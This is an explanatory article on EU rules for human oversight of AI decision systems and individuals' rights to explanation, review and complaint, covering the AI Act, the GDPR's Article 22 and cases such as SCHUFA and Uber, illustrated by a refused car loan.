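# Human oversight of AI systems and the right to reach a human when an AI output is disputed

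## Who is involved when an AI system decides about a person

Organisations use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a welfare benefit or a visa. Laws on AI and on personal data require a person to be involved, but in different ways. One rule may require a person to monitor the system while it runs. Another may entitle the individual to have a person review a single decision, to reach someone at the organisation, or to complain to a public authority. Lawyers, companies and journalists often call all of these "human oversight". The differences matter most to people who believe the system got a decision wrong. European Union law has the fullest set of such rules, spread over several statutes.

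### A refused loan

A woman in an EU country applies online to a bank for an unsecured loan of €9,000 to buy a used car, which she needs to get to work. The bank runs her application and account history through a scoring system it bought from a software company. The system rates her as a poor risk, and an hour later the bank emails her a refusal without giving reasons. She thinks the score is wrong, and she cannot tell whether anyone at the bank looked at her application before the email went out.

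The score is the system's *output*, and the refusal is the *decision*, the act that changes her position. The same score might have led to a loan at a bank with a lower threshold, or at this bank if an employee had set the score aside. The EU's AI Act, its main statute on AI, separates the two less sharply, because its definition of an AI system includes "decisions" among the outputs a system can generate, along with predictions, content and recommendations. But even when the software triggers the refusal by itself, the bank chose to let the score have that effect.

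The Act calls the software company the *provider* and the bank the *deployer*. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A bank that built its own scoring system would be both. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a bank might also take on a provider's obligations if its loan officers assessed applicants with a general-purpose chatbot, because the bank would be choosing a high-risk purpose for the tool.

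Data protection law assigns roles differently. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the bank is the *controller* because it decides why and how to process the applicant's data. The software company could also be a controller if it calculated scores from its own records, as credit agencies do. The applicant is the *affected person*, a term the AI Act uses but does not define. She deals only with the bank and may never learn the provider's name.

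### Four things the applicant might want

An applicant who is refused a loan may want someone at the bank who will take her call and can find her file. She may want reasons for the refusal, or a new decision from somebody with the authority to approve the loan. Or she may want an investigation of the system, because she suspects that it marks down everyone with a short employment history.

An applicant who is refused a car loan can get any one of four things without the others: contact with a person, an explanation, a new decision or an investigation. A call-centre employee may be helpful but have no power over the loan. A full and honest explanation does not reverse the refusal. A new decision may get her the car but leave the next applicant facing the same software. An investigation may force the provider to fix the software two years later without anyone reopening her file.

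| What she wants | Whom she asks | Main EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Someone to talk to | The bank | Consumer credit law (labour and platform law in other disputes) |
| Reasons | The bank | AI Act, Article 86; GDPR; consumer credit law |
| A new decision | The bank | GDPR, Article 22; consumer credit law |
| An investigation | A market surveillance authority, for the system; a data protection authority, for the use of her data | AI Act, Article 85; GDPR |

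The AI Act is product safety law, and it treats a scoring system somewhat as EU law treats a lift or a toy. The provider shows that the product meets set requirements and attaches the CE marking to declare this, and *market surveillance authorities* check what is on the market. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives one reason for it that concerns individuals: people often cannot find out why a system reached its result, which makes unfair treatment in hiring or public benefits hard to detect. Most of the Act's duties, however, fall on companies, and authorities enforce them.

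The applicant herself can use two provisions of the Act. Under Article 85, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* quotes from the consolidated text, anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work. Article 86, in the wording given by the data protection consultancy DATUREX, entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Neither article entitles her to a new decision. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but it does not give her a right to reach the person overseeing the system.

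The GDPR gives a loan applicant rights that she can exercise directly against the bank. She can obtain a copy of her data and have errors corrected. If a decision with serious effects on her is based solely on automated processing, Article 22 lets her ask for a human to intervene. The European Commission has noted that the GDPR's principles of data minimisation and accuracy also govern the data lenders use in credit checks. The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, so she can rely on both laws.

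Consumer law is the most direct of the three for a borrower. The Consumer Credit Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), covers an ordinary car loan but not loans secured by a mortgage. According to the European Parliament's summary, the consumer should have a right to human intervention by the creditor whenever a credit check involves automated processing, even if the machine did not act alone. Under Article 18(8), which the legal site Lawplayer carries, human intervention includes three of the applicant's four wishes: an explanation of the assessment, the chance to state one's own view, and the chance to request a review of the credit decision. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures* gives 20 November 2026 as the starting date. A directive works through national statutes,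 so her position depends on whether her own country has passed one.

Labour and platform law provide similar protections in other relationships. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 provides for explanations, a contact person and human review for people who find work through apps, for instance when the app's operator suspends their account. The Digital Services Act of 2022 bars online platforms from deciding users' complaints about removed posts or suspended accounts by automated means alone. Protection is uneven across these laws, so a courier locked out of a delivery app may have a clearer path to a human than a job applicant rejected by a CV filter, who has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

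### What makes a system high-risk

How much of the AI Act applies to the scoring system depends on whether the system is *high-risk*, the category with the strictest duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can fall into this category.

A system is normally high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. It names specific uses in these areas, such as filtering job applications, evaluating exam results, assessing eligibility for public benefits, and pricing life and health insurance. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish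 their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud.

Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. Disputes like the applicant's arise mostly under Annex III, and Article 86 applies only to systems listed there. A patient who disputes the result of diagnostic software that is high-risk only as a medical device would therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

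Article 6(3) lets a provider treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision, and if it meets one of four conditions. It must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of completed human work, detect patterns in past human decisions without replacing them, or do preparatory work for an assessment. Software that sorts incoming loan applications by type might qualify. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system.

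The bank's scoring system cannot use this exemption. An Annex III system is always high-risk if it performs *profiling*, the GDPR's term for automated evaluation of personal aspects such as someone's economic situation or reliability. It is hard to see how anyone could score a borrower without profiling. William Fry also reads the draft guidelines to mean that a system that evaluates creditworthiness is high-risk whatever else it does.

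The guidelines also clarify what point 5(b) covers. According to DLA Piper, the Commission distinguishes *creditworthiness*, a person's ability and willingness to pay, from a *credit score*, which expresses that assessment as a number. A system that evaluates either is covered. Mortgages, bank accounts and ordinary loans count as essential services, but premium credit cards and special loans, such as those for leisure, do not. The applicant's car loan therefore counts. A holiday loan may not, but a bank that scores all its borrowers with one system would still be using a high-risk system, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. The fraud exception is narrow and applies only if fraud detection is the system's main purpose. The guidelines are a non-binding draft of the Commission's view, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

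### When the rules apply

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its first prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Act has applied generally since 2 August 2026. The rules for Annex III systems were due on that same day. The EU postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the AI Omnibus. Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers, now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. (A separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR and was still under negotiation in autumn 2026.)

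The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and Parliament and Council adopted it on 16 and 29 June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Parliament and Council justified the delay by the late arrival of technical standards and of national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first harmonised standard only in October 2026. The list of high-risk uses in Annex III did not change. The Commission reviewed it in May 2026 and saw no immediate need to amend it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

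The legal guide *Section 4* shows that Articles 85 and 86 belong to Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone. The applicant can therefore complain to a market surveillance authority today, but until December 2027 neither the bank nor the provider owes the high-risk duties that such a complaint would most naturally concern. Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but only to high-risk systems. The article that makes Annex III systems high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so she would be unwise to rely on Article 86 before then.

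She may have to wait much longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the cut-off date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 39 that a whole model line qualifies if one unit was on the market by then. If the software company sold its scoring system to a single bank in 2026 and leaves the design alone, other banks can keep buying it after December 2027 without the new obligations. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but there is none for private lenders. For a loan refused in December 2026, and possibly for one refused in 2029, the applicant has to rely on the GDPR and consumer credit law.

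### Where the demand for a human came from

In 1974 the French public learned of a government plan to link files on citizens through a single identification number, and the outcry led to the data protection law of 6 January 1978. Under that law, courts could not base a decision assessing human conduct on automated processing that defined a person's profile or personality. Administrative and private decisions could use such processing, but not as their only basis. The law also entitled people to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

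Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive brought into European law a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of personal aspects such as creditworthiness. The directive allowed exceptions with safeguards, for example by letting people give their point of view, but it did not expressly give them a right to human intervention. The GDPR, which replaced the directive in May 2018, added that right in Article 22.

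These rules all concern a decision about one person, but in 2019 attention moved to the systems themselves. That April, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines that listed "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements for trustworthy AI. In May, the countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, adopted principles that called for safeguards such as a capacity for human determination, and for people harmed by an AI system to be able to challenge the outcome. Neither document was binding. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* observes that governments elsewhere mostly stayed with guidelines of this kind, while the EU chose binding rules. In 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which would make oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. The proposal contained no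 right to complain or to receive an explanation, and the European Parliament pressed for both during the negotiations.

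## Human oversight of a system under the EU AI Act

The oversight requirement that the Commission proposed in 2021 became Article 14 of the AI Act. Its first paragraph, as given in the July 2026 consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. It must also work when a system is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee, such as when a bank applies a score built for car loans to overdrafts.

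The fourth paragraph of Article 14 lists five things that overseers must be able to do. The article has no one-line definition of human oversight, but going by this list, it is the ability of assigned people to monitor, interpret, override and stop a system while it is in use. The provider must enable overseers to act, but a system may be fully compliant even if, for example, the loan officer using it has never overridden a score.

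### The five abilities in the loan case

The list applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so the requirements vary with the system. The scoring software of the bank that refused the car loan can serve as an example, assuming that the high-risk rules, due in December 2027, already apply to it.

Overseers must understand what the system can and cannot do, and be able to monitor it for anomalies. An overseer at the bank would need to know, for instance, that the score is less reliable for people with a short employment history. They would also need figures on the system as a whole, because an employee who reads applications one at a time would probably miss a rise in refusals from 20% to 35% in the week after a software update.

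They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. A loan officer who sees the label "poor risk" before opening the file may read everything in it as confirming the label. This is the weakest item on the list, because an officer can know about the tendency and still give in to it. Experiments can test whether people catch errors in practice.

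The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. To interpret a score of 412, the officer needs to know the scale, how many applicants with that score fail to repay, and which facts lowered it. In its guide to Article 14, AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, recommends counterfactuals, which are statements of what would have had to be different for the result to change. An officer who learns that one more year in the same job would have changed the result can ask whether that year should matter.

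The fourth ability matters most to the applicant. An overseer must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The officer could assess her application by hand, or approve the loan despite the score. The software has to permit this. The officer cannot override the score if the bank's program will not release money below a score of 450, whatever the officer enters.

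Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, with a stop button or a similar procedure. For loan software, a safe state is presumably one in which applications wait for a person, because refusing them all automatically would harm the applicants.

### What the provider builds and what the bank must do

Article 14 allows two types of oversight measure, and a system may rely on either or both. The provider builds the first type into the system before sale, where technically feasible. The provider also identifies the second type before sale, but the deployer carries it out. For example, a company that sells credit-scoring software to a bank might build in a chart of refusal rates, a field for the loan officer's own decision and a switch that suspends scoring. It might also specify that a trained officer should check every score close to the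 bank's threshold.

In both cases the provider identifies the measures, so a software company has to anticipate how a bank it may hardly know will organise its lending staff. AESIA gives the deployer more of this work than Article 14 itself does. It expects the bank to work out which legal requirements its lending process must meet, confirm through acceptance tests that the system meets them, and adapt the provider's instructions to its own organisation.

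Article 26(2) requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Without this duty, a provider could supply excellent oversight tools and the bank could assign nobody to use them. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) mentions the oversight duty alongside the duty to inform people that a deployer is using AI on them. Authority may be the hardest condition to meet, because an override button is of little use to an officer whose manager counts every override as a mistake.

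McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody says who the human in the loop is or how companies should meet the requirement. The complaint is fair, since neither article of the Act specifies a job title, a qualification, a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. The wording is vague because it has to fit a bank, a hospital and a border post, but it leaves considerable discretion to a bank that wants to do the minimum. McClune also describes companies that dismissed senior staff to pay for AI and then rehired them as contractors, often at a higher rate, to supervise the software. This is an opinion piece, and it does not establish how common the practice is.

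### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people by their face or another personal trait without their active involvement. According to Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Commission's draft excludes a door sensor that a person steps up to, but includes software that identifies the writer of a fraudulent message from typing patterns.

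The deployer of such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose a stadium may lawfully use such a system, and its cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans. A steward could not turn the visitor away because of the match alone, or after only one colleague had checked it. Because the checks must be separate, the second person presumably cannot just countersign the first person's conclusion.

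The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A police force cannot exempt itself, because the exception needs a basis in law. But the exception lets legislators remove the strictest rule in Article 14 where mistakes do the most harm, since a person may lose their liberty or their right to stay in a country because of a false match. The rest of Article 14 still applies.

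### In the loop, on the loop and in command

Outside biometrics, Article 14 does not specify whether a person must approve each output before it takes effect. AESIA's guide defines three oversight arrangements that designers commonly distinguish.

With a *human in the loop*, a person intervenes in every action of the system. The software would propose refusing the car loan, and the bank would not email the applicant until an officer had confirmed the refusal. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself, and a person checks the results afterwards and can reverse them. The applicant would get her refusal within the hour, and an officer would review the day's refusals the next morning. A *human in command* bears ultimate responsibility for the system and makes the critical decisions about it. At the bank, this might be the credit committee that set the threshold, chose the software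 and could withdraw it. AESIA wants every system to have a human in command, in addition to whichever other arrangement the deployer chooses.

Usage of the term "on the loop" varies, even within AESIA's own guide. The introduction appears to describe the on-the-loop model under the name "human control", as the ability to intervene during the system's life cycle and to monitor its operation. That could mean watching the system live, whereas the guide's later definition concerns correction after the event. A bank that reports having "a human on the loop" could therefore mean that someone monitors the system live or that someone reviews it afterwards.

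For high-risk systems, AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop, even where the volume of actions is high. It has reservations about the on-the-loop model because damage to fundamental rights may be difficult to reverse. This goes further than Article 14, which requires only that oversight measures be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. A bank could argue that it can easily reverse a refused car loan and that a check the next morning is enough. AESIA leaves the choice of oversight model to the deployer and asks the provider to supply the technical means. An applicant who knows that the bank complies with Article 14 therefore cannot tell whether anyone looked at her application before the refusal was sent.

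### Adding a human does not make a system low-risk

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by leaving the final decision to a person. In the words of Data Protection Report, there is no "human-in-the-loop exemption". A system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and a human in the process does not change that purpose. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight cannot also be a reason to classify a system as not high-risk.

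Human involvement can still matter indirectly, because it may help a provider show that a system meets one of the conditions for exemption under Article 6(3), such as doing only preparatory work. The Commission reads these conditions narrowly. Software that gives an official the relevant legal provisions may be preparatory, but software that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case is not, because the Commission considers its role decisive. Even sorting documents into "useful" and "less useful" for the official who will read them goes beyond a narrow procedural task. This seems right, because an official who starts from a ready-made evaluation, or never reads the documents marked less useful, makes a different decision from one who starts with the file.

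The draft also describes what a human check should involve. One exemption covers software that detects departures from past patterns of decision-making, as long as it does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without "proper human review". The Commission says a proper review is meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer considers the software's result together with the elements of the original assessment, and the software has to flag any discrepancy and provide information about it. The passage interprets Article 6(3) and does not govern the overseers of high-risk systems, but it would be odd if the Commission later expected less of them.

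Hogan Lovells also reports that, under the draft, software that handles complaints after a loan decision does not count as credit scoring. If an applicant writes to the bank to dispute a refusal and an AI system answers, the credit-scoring category would not bring the answering system under Article 14.

The consultation on the draft ran until 23 June 2026 and covered only classification. The Commission has promised separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers, and these will have to explain Article 14.

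### Spanish guidance and an unfinished standard

AESIA's guide, revised on 10 December 2025, is one of the more detailed official attempts to show how to apply Article 14 in practice. It came out of Spain's pilot regulatory sandbox, in which companies and authorities worked through the Act's requirements together. The guide is not binding, and it uses two invented examples throughout, a system that proposes amounts of aid for families and a smart insulin pump.

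Its most concrete idea is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to see whether its users notice. In the aid example, the software proposes an amount that does not fit the family's income and needs. The official has to spot this, mark it as an error and enter the correct range. AESIA restricts the mode to test environments, because a planted error in live operation could become a real one. The precaution is sensible, but it weakens the test, because officials who know they are in an exercise will probably look harder than they do in their daily work.

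AESIA also asks for training that ends in an assessment, a way to deactivate the system immediately, and a plan for continuing the work without it. The system should record both the action it proposed and the action the responsible person took. A bank could use these records to see how often officers depart from the score. If they never did so in ten thousand files, a supervisor would have good reason to ask whether they were using their own judgment, though the pattern alone would not prove that they weren't.

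Providers are likely to pay more attention to harmonised standards than to guides. As European Parliament Research explains, the Act presumes that a high-risk system complies with a requirement if it conforms to the corresponding standard published in the EU's Official Journal. AESIA's guide refers to a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, but that reference is out of date. In CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a May 2026 draft, Part 1 is titled "Logging", and oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3.

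The German standards institute published the oversight draft on 7 August 2026 and set a public enquiry period until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The contents list divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring. It also includes headings on overload, testing for automation bias and, for biometric systems, the independence of reviewers. If the final standard keeps retrospective review as a separate category, it may be more permissive than AESIA about having a human on the loop. According to the scope statement in BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A bank that buys its software is not the main audience, so the standard may do little to settle how many officers the bank needs or how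 much time they should have.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to have the AI Act standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026, including a small drafting group for six of the most delayed texts. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a draft that wins its enquiry vote may now be published without the usual formal vote. Even so, the oversight standard was still in development in late October 2026.

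### Hard cases

Suppose a bank employee who monitors the scoring system is allowed to switch it off but not to change results that have already gone out. On Thursday she notices that the software has treated missing employment dates as unemployment since Monday's update. She stops it, but 300 people have already received refusals. Article 14 lists the power to stop a system separately from the power to disregard, override or reverse its output, which suggests that a stop button is not enough. A provider could reply that the word "or" makes these powers alternatives, and that switching the system off is one way of deciding not to use it, but on that reading the word "reverse" would add almost nothing. The draft standard that DIN published has separate headings for disregard, override, reverse and transition to a safe state, so its drafters seem to regard them as different functions. The bank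 can divide these functions among several people, but somebody should hold each one. Reversing the outputs would still correct only the scores, because Article 14 does not oblige the bank to reopen the 300 refusals.

An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out a chain of steps by itself, can act too fast for a person to follow. It might fetch an applicant's bank statements, query a credit agency, calculate a score and send a refusal within seconds, for hundreds of people at once. The European Commission treats linked components as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, and its draft expressly includes agents, so a provider cannot escape the rules by presenting each step as a minor tool. Article 14 does not require anyone to follow each step, but it does require effective oversight, and oversight can hardly be effective unless a person can act before the harm becomes irreversible.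 A stop button is no use if the agent finishes before anyone can reach it. In AESIA's insulin example, a doctor confirms each dose before the patient receives it, because nobody can take back an injection. A refused loan is easier to put right, so a review the next morning by someone with the power to reverse it might do, although by then the applicant may have lost the car the loan was for. In lending, the bank also largely chooses the speed. It could let the agent prepare cases at full speed and hold every refusal until an officer has read it. The draft standard has headings on reaction time and on the technical infeasibility of real-time intervention, so its drafters evidently expect systems that act faster than their overseers can.

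A loan officer might also have training, time and an override button but not know how often the system is wrong. Article 14 does not mention error rates, yet it is hard to see how anyone could "properly understand" a system's limitations without them. If 70 of every 100 applicants rated as poor risks would in fact repay, an officer who knows this will treat the rating as a reason to look more closely, but one who does not may treat it as final. In AESIA's aid example, the system shows officials how accurate its predictions have been and how consistently it treats similar families.

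Lenders face an extra obstacle because a bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. It can count the approved borrowers who default, but to learn how many refused applicants would have repaid, it has to estimate the number or lend to some low scorers. The woman who wanted the car loan believes she would have repaid. An overseer who sees only the default rate knows about the bank's losses but not how many applicants were refused loans they would have repaid.

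### Systems already in use

All of this assumes that Article 14 applies to the system, but Article 111(2) exempts older systems until their design changes significantly. The European Commission's draft guidelines give the cut-off as 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus has since amended Article 111(2), so the draft is no longer a reliable source for the date.

How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. Recital 177 of the Act equates it in substance with a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. This test is hard to apply to older systems, because a system sold before the rules applied never had to go through that assessment. Lenders routinely refit the same scoring model to new repayment data, for example. That falls somewhere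 between changing the colour scheme of the officer's screen, which is surely not significant, and replacing the whole model with one of a different type, which surely is. The exemption also gives a provider some reason to leave an old design unchanged, even if it lacks a workable override.

Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes, so someone who claims a welfare benefit should eventually have Article 14 oversight even when an old system assesses their eligibility. Components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems, such as its visa database, have until 31 December 2030 if they were on the market before 2 August 2027.

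### No claim for the affected person

Even where Article 14 applies in full, it does not entitle the applicant to demand anything from the bank. It requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 requires the bank to assign people to that oversight. Article 14 refers to the person being assessed only as one of the people whose health, safety or fundamental rights may be at risk.

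A bank officer can oversee a credit-scoring system well without ever opening a particular loan applicant's file. If the officer watches refusal rates and they look normal, a wrong score for one applicant will pass unnoticed. The officer can override that score, but Article 14 does not require the officer to consider doing so when the applicant asks. If the bank has assigned nobody to oversee the system, she can report this to a market surveillance authority once the duty to assign someone applies. The authority may act against the bank, but her loan may still be refused. To have someone reconsider her case, she needs a different legal basis, such as Article 22 of the GDPR.

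## Human review of an individual decision under data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation that relies on one of the three exceptions usually has to let the person ask for a human review. Unlike the AI Act's high-risk rules, Article 22 already applies, and it covers old systems as well as new ones, and simple points formulas as well as neural networks.

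Article 22 applies to the car loan applicant if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it affects her seriously. The bank then needs an exception, which determines the safeguards it owes her. If any of the three conditions is not met, Article 22 gives her no right to a review, although the rest of the GDPR still protects her data.

### The tests in order

The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71 in its explanatory preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. A bank's refusal of credit is clearly a decision. It was uncertain whether the credit score behind the refusal could be one too until the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on the question in 2023.

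The next test is whether a person took part. The decision is solely automated if the bank's software sends a refusal to everyone who scores below 450, but not if an officer reads the file and considers approving the loan before deciding against it. Many cases fall in between, such as when an officer confirms a whole list of refusals with one click. The applicant will normally have to ask the bank which of these happened.

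The main guidance on the third test is still the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*, which the Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection authorities, revised in February 2018. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them. A legal effect changes someone's rights or legal status, as when an authority denies housing benefit. An effect may be similarly significant if it considerably alters a person's circumstances, lasts a long time or excludes them from something. The guidelines' examples include decisions that affect access to credit, jobs, health care and education. Refusing an applicant a €9,000 loan for a car she needs to get to work should qualify. A shop's refusal to let her pay for €60 shoes in instalments might not, and most targeted advertising does not.

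A solely automated decision with such effects is lawful only if it is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The limits are tighter if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

The bank would probably rely on the contract exception. The authorities read "necessary" narrowly, so automation does not qualify if an effective and less intrusive method exists. They accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to produce a shortlist. The Court of Justice was similarly strict about contractual necessity elsewhere in the GDPR in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), where it asked whether the processing was objectively indispensable to the contract and whether workable, less intrusive alternatives existed. By this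 standard, an online lender with 30,000 applications a day has a much better case than a local bank with 30.

Explicit consent is a doubtful alternative for the bank. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and it hardly is if applicants have no other way to apply. Authorisation by law matters more for public bodies, though recital 71 also mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion.

A bank that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. According to the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and ability to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds, such as a letter from her employer confirming that her job is permanent. The bank normally has one month to tell her what it has done about her request, but it does not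 have to approve the loan. If legislation authorises the automated decision, it must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not specify them. Someone who loses a benefit through an automated decision may therefore have to look for a right to human review in national law.

Under these tests, a bank falls outside Article 22 if its officer properly considers every application before refusing it. The bank then owes the applicant no review under that article, even if the officer was wrong. Article 22 protects people from decisions made with no human involvement, but it does not entitle them to have a human's decision reviewed by someone else.

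### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that supplies lenders with scores predicting how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court documents call OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency what data it held about her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

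The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to take further action against SCHUFA. OQ challenged this before the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice. If SCHUFA was right, people in OQ's position could easily be left without an explanation from either company. The agency would have calculated a score but decided nothing. The lender would have made the decision, perhaps with an employee involved, but without knowing how the agency calculated the score.

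In its judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the automated calculation of a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when establishing, implementing or ending a contract with the person. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness as a probability. Nobody disputed that the calculation was profiling. The referring court in Wiesbaden had found that lenders refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was insufficient, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant.

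The Court also reasoned that if only the lender's act counted as the decision, companies could circumvent Article 22 by splitting the process between them. The person would lose access to information about the logic of the score, because the agency would not have to provide it and the lender generally would not have it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court specified what kind of explanation people can demand.

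The judgment does not specify how much reliance counts as "strong". The phrase "almost all cases" describes the Wiesbaden court's finding and is not a legal threshold. If a lender refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score, the score is decisive by any reasonable standard. But the agency has a good argument that the lender made the decision if the lender refuses 60 and approves 40 after looking at their income. The applicant cannot see the figures that would settle the matter, because they are in the lender's files.

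The ruling also makes it harder for a credit agency to find an exception. The agency usually has no contract with the person it scores, so the contract exception is hard to apply. SCHUFA could point to a provision on scoring in German data protection law, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was compatible with the GDPR, and the Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court. In practice, a reviewer at the agency can correct a score but cannot grant a loan, so a person in OQ's position may need the agency to correct the score and then the lender to reconsider.

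In the car loan case, the bank runs the scoring software itself, so scoring and lending are not split between two companies. *SCHUFA* may still help the applicant if an officer signed the refusal but simply followed the score. In December 2023 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied *SCHUFA* to software that the public employment service used to sort jobseekers by how likely they were to find work. Counsellors made the final decisions, but the court held that the sorting could itself be an automated decision if it strongly guided them. This seems right, because a jobseeker is no better protected when the person who follows the score works for the organisation that calculated it.

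### What makes human involvement meaningful

The data protection authorities warn in their guidelines that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies an automatically generated profile without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who should consider all the relevant data.

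Human involvement is therefore meaningful if the person has the authority, information and time to reach a different result. The guidelines mention authority and information directly. The need for time follows from these, because the person has to read the data in order to consider it.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard on 4 April 2023, in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers whom it suspected of fraud. Uber said that members of a specialist risk team had examined the cases, and the district court accepted this in 2021. But the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the human role was much more than symbolic, partly because the company had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. It therefore treated the deactivations as solely automated decisions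 with significant effects on the drivers.

The ruling is important because it expected Uber to prove what its employees had done before closing an account. A driver can show that the account is closed, but cannot know what an employee in another country did beforehand. If a company only had to assert that a team had looked at the case, Article 22 would protect hardly anyone. The bank in the car loan case would need similar evidence, such as a record of what the officer opened, how long the file was open and what the officer concluded.

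The Ola ruling concerned less dramatic decisions. Ola's systems assigned drivers fraud probability scores and earnings profiles, and the court ordered the company to explain how it used them in automated decisions. A single ride matters little to a driver, but a system that repeatedly assigns the better rides to others can reduce a driver's income as effectively as a suspension.

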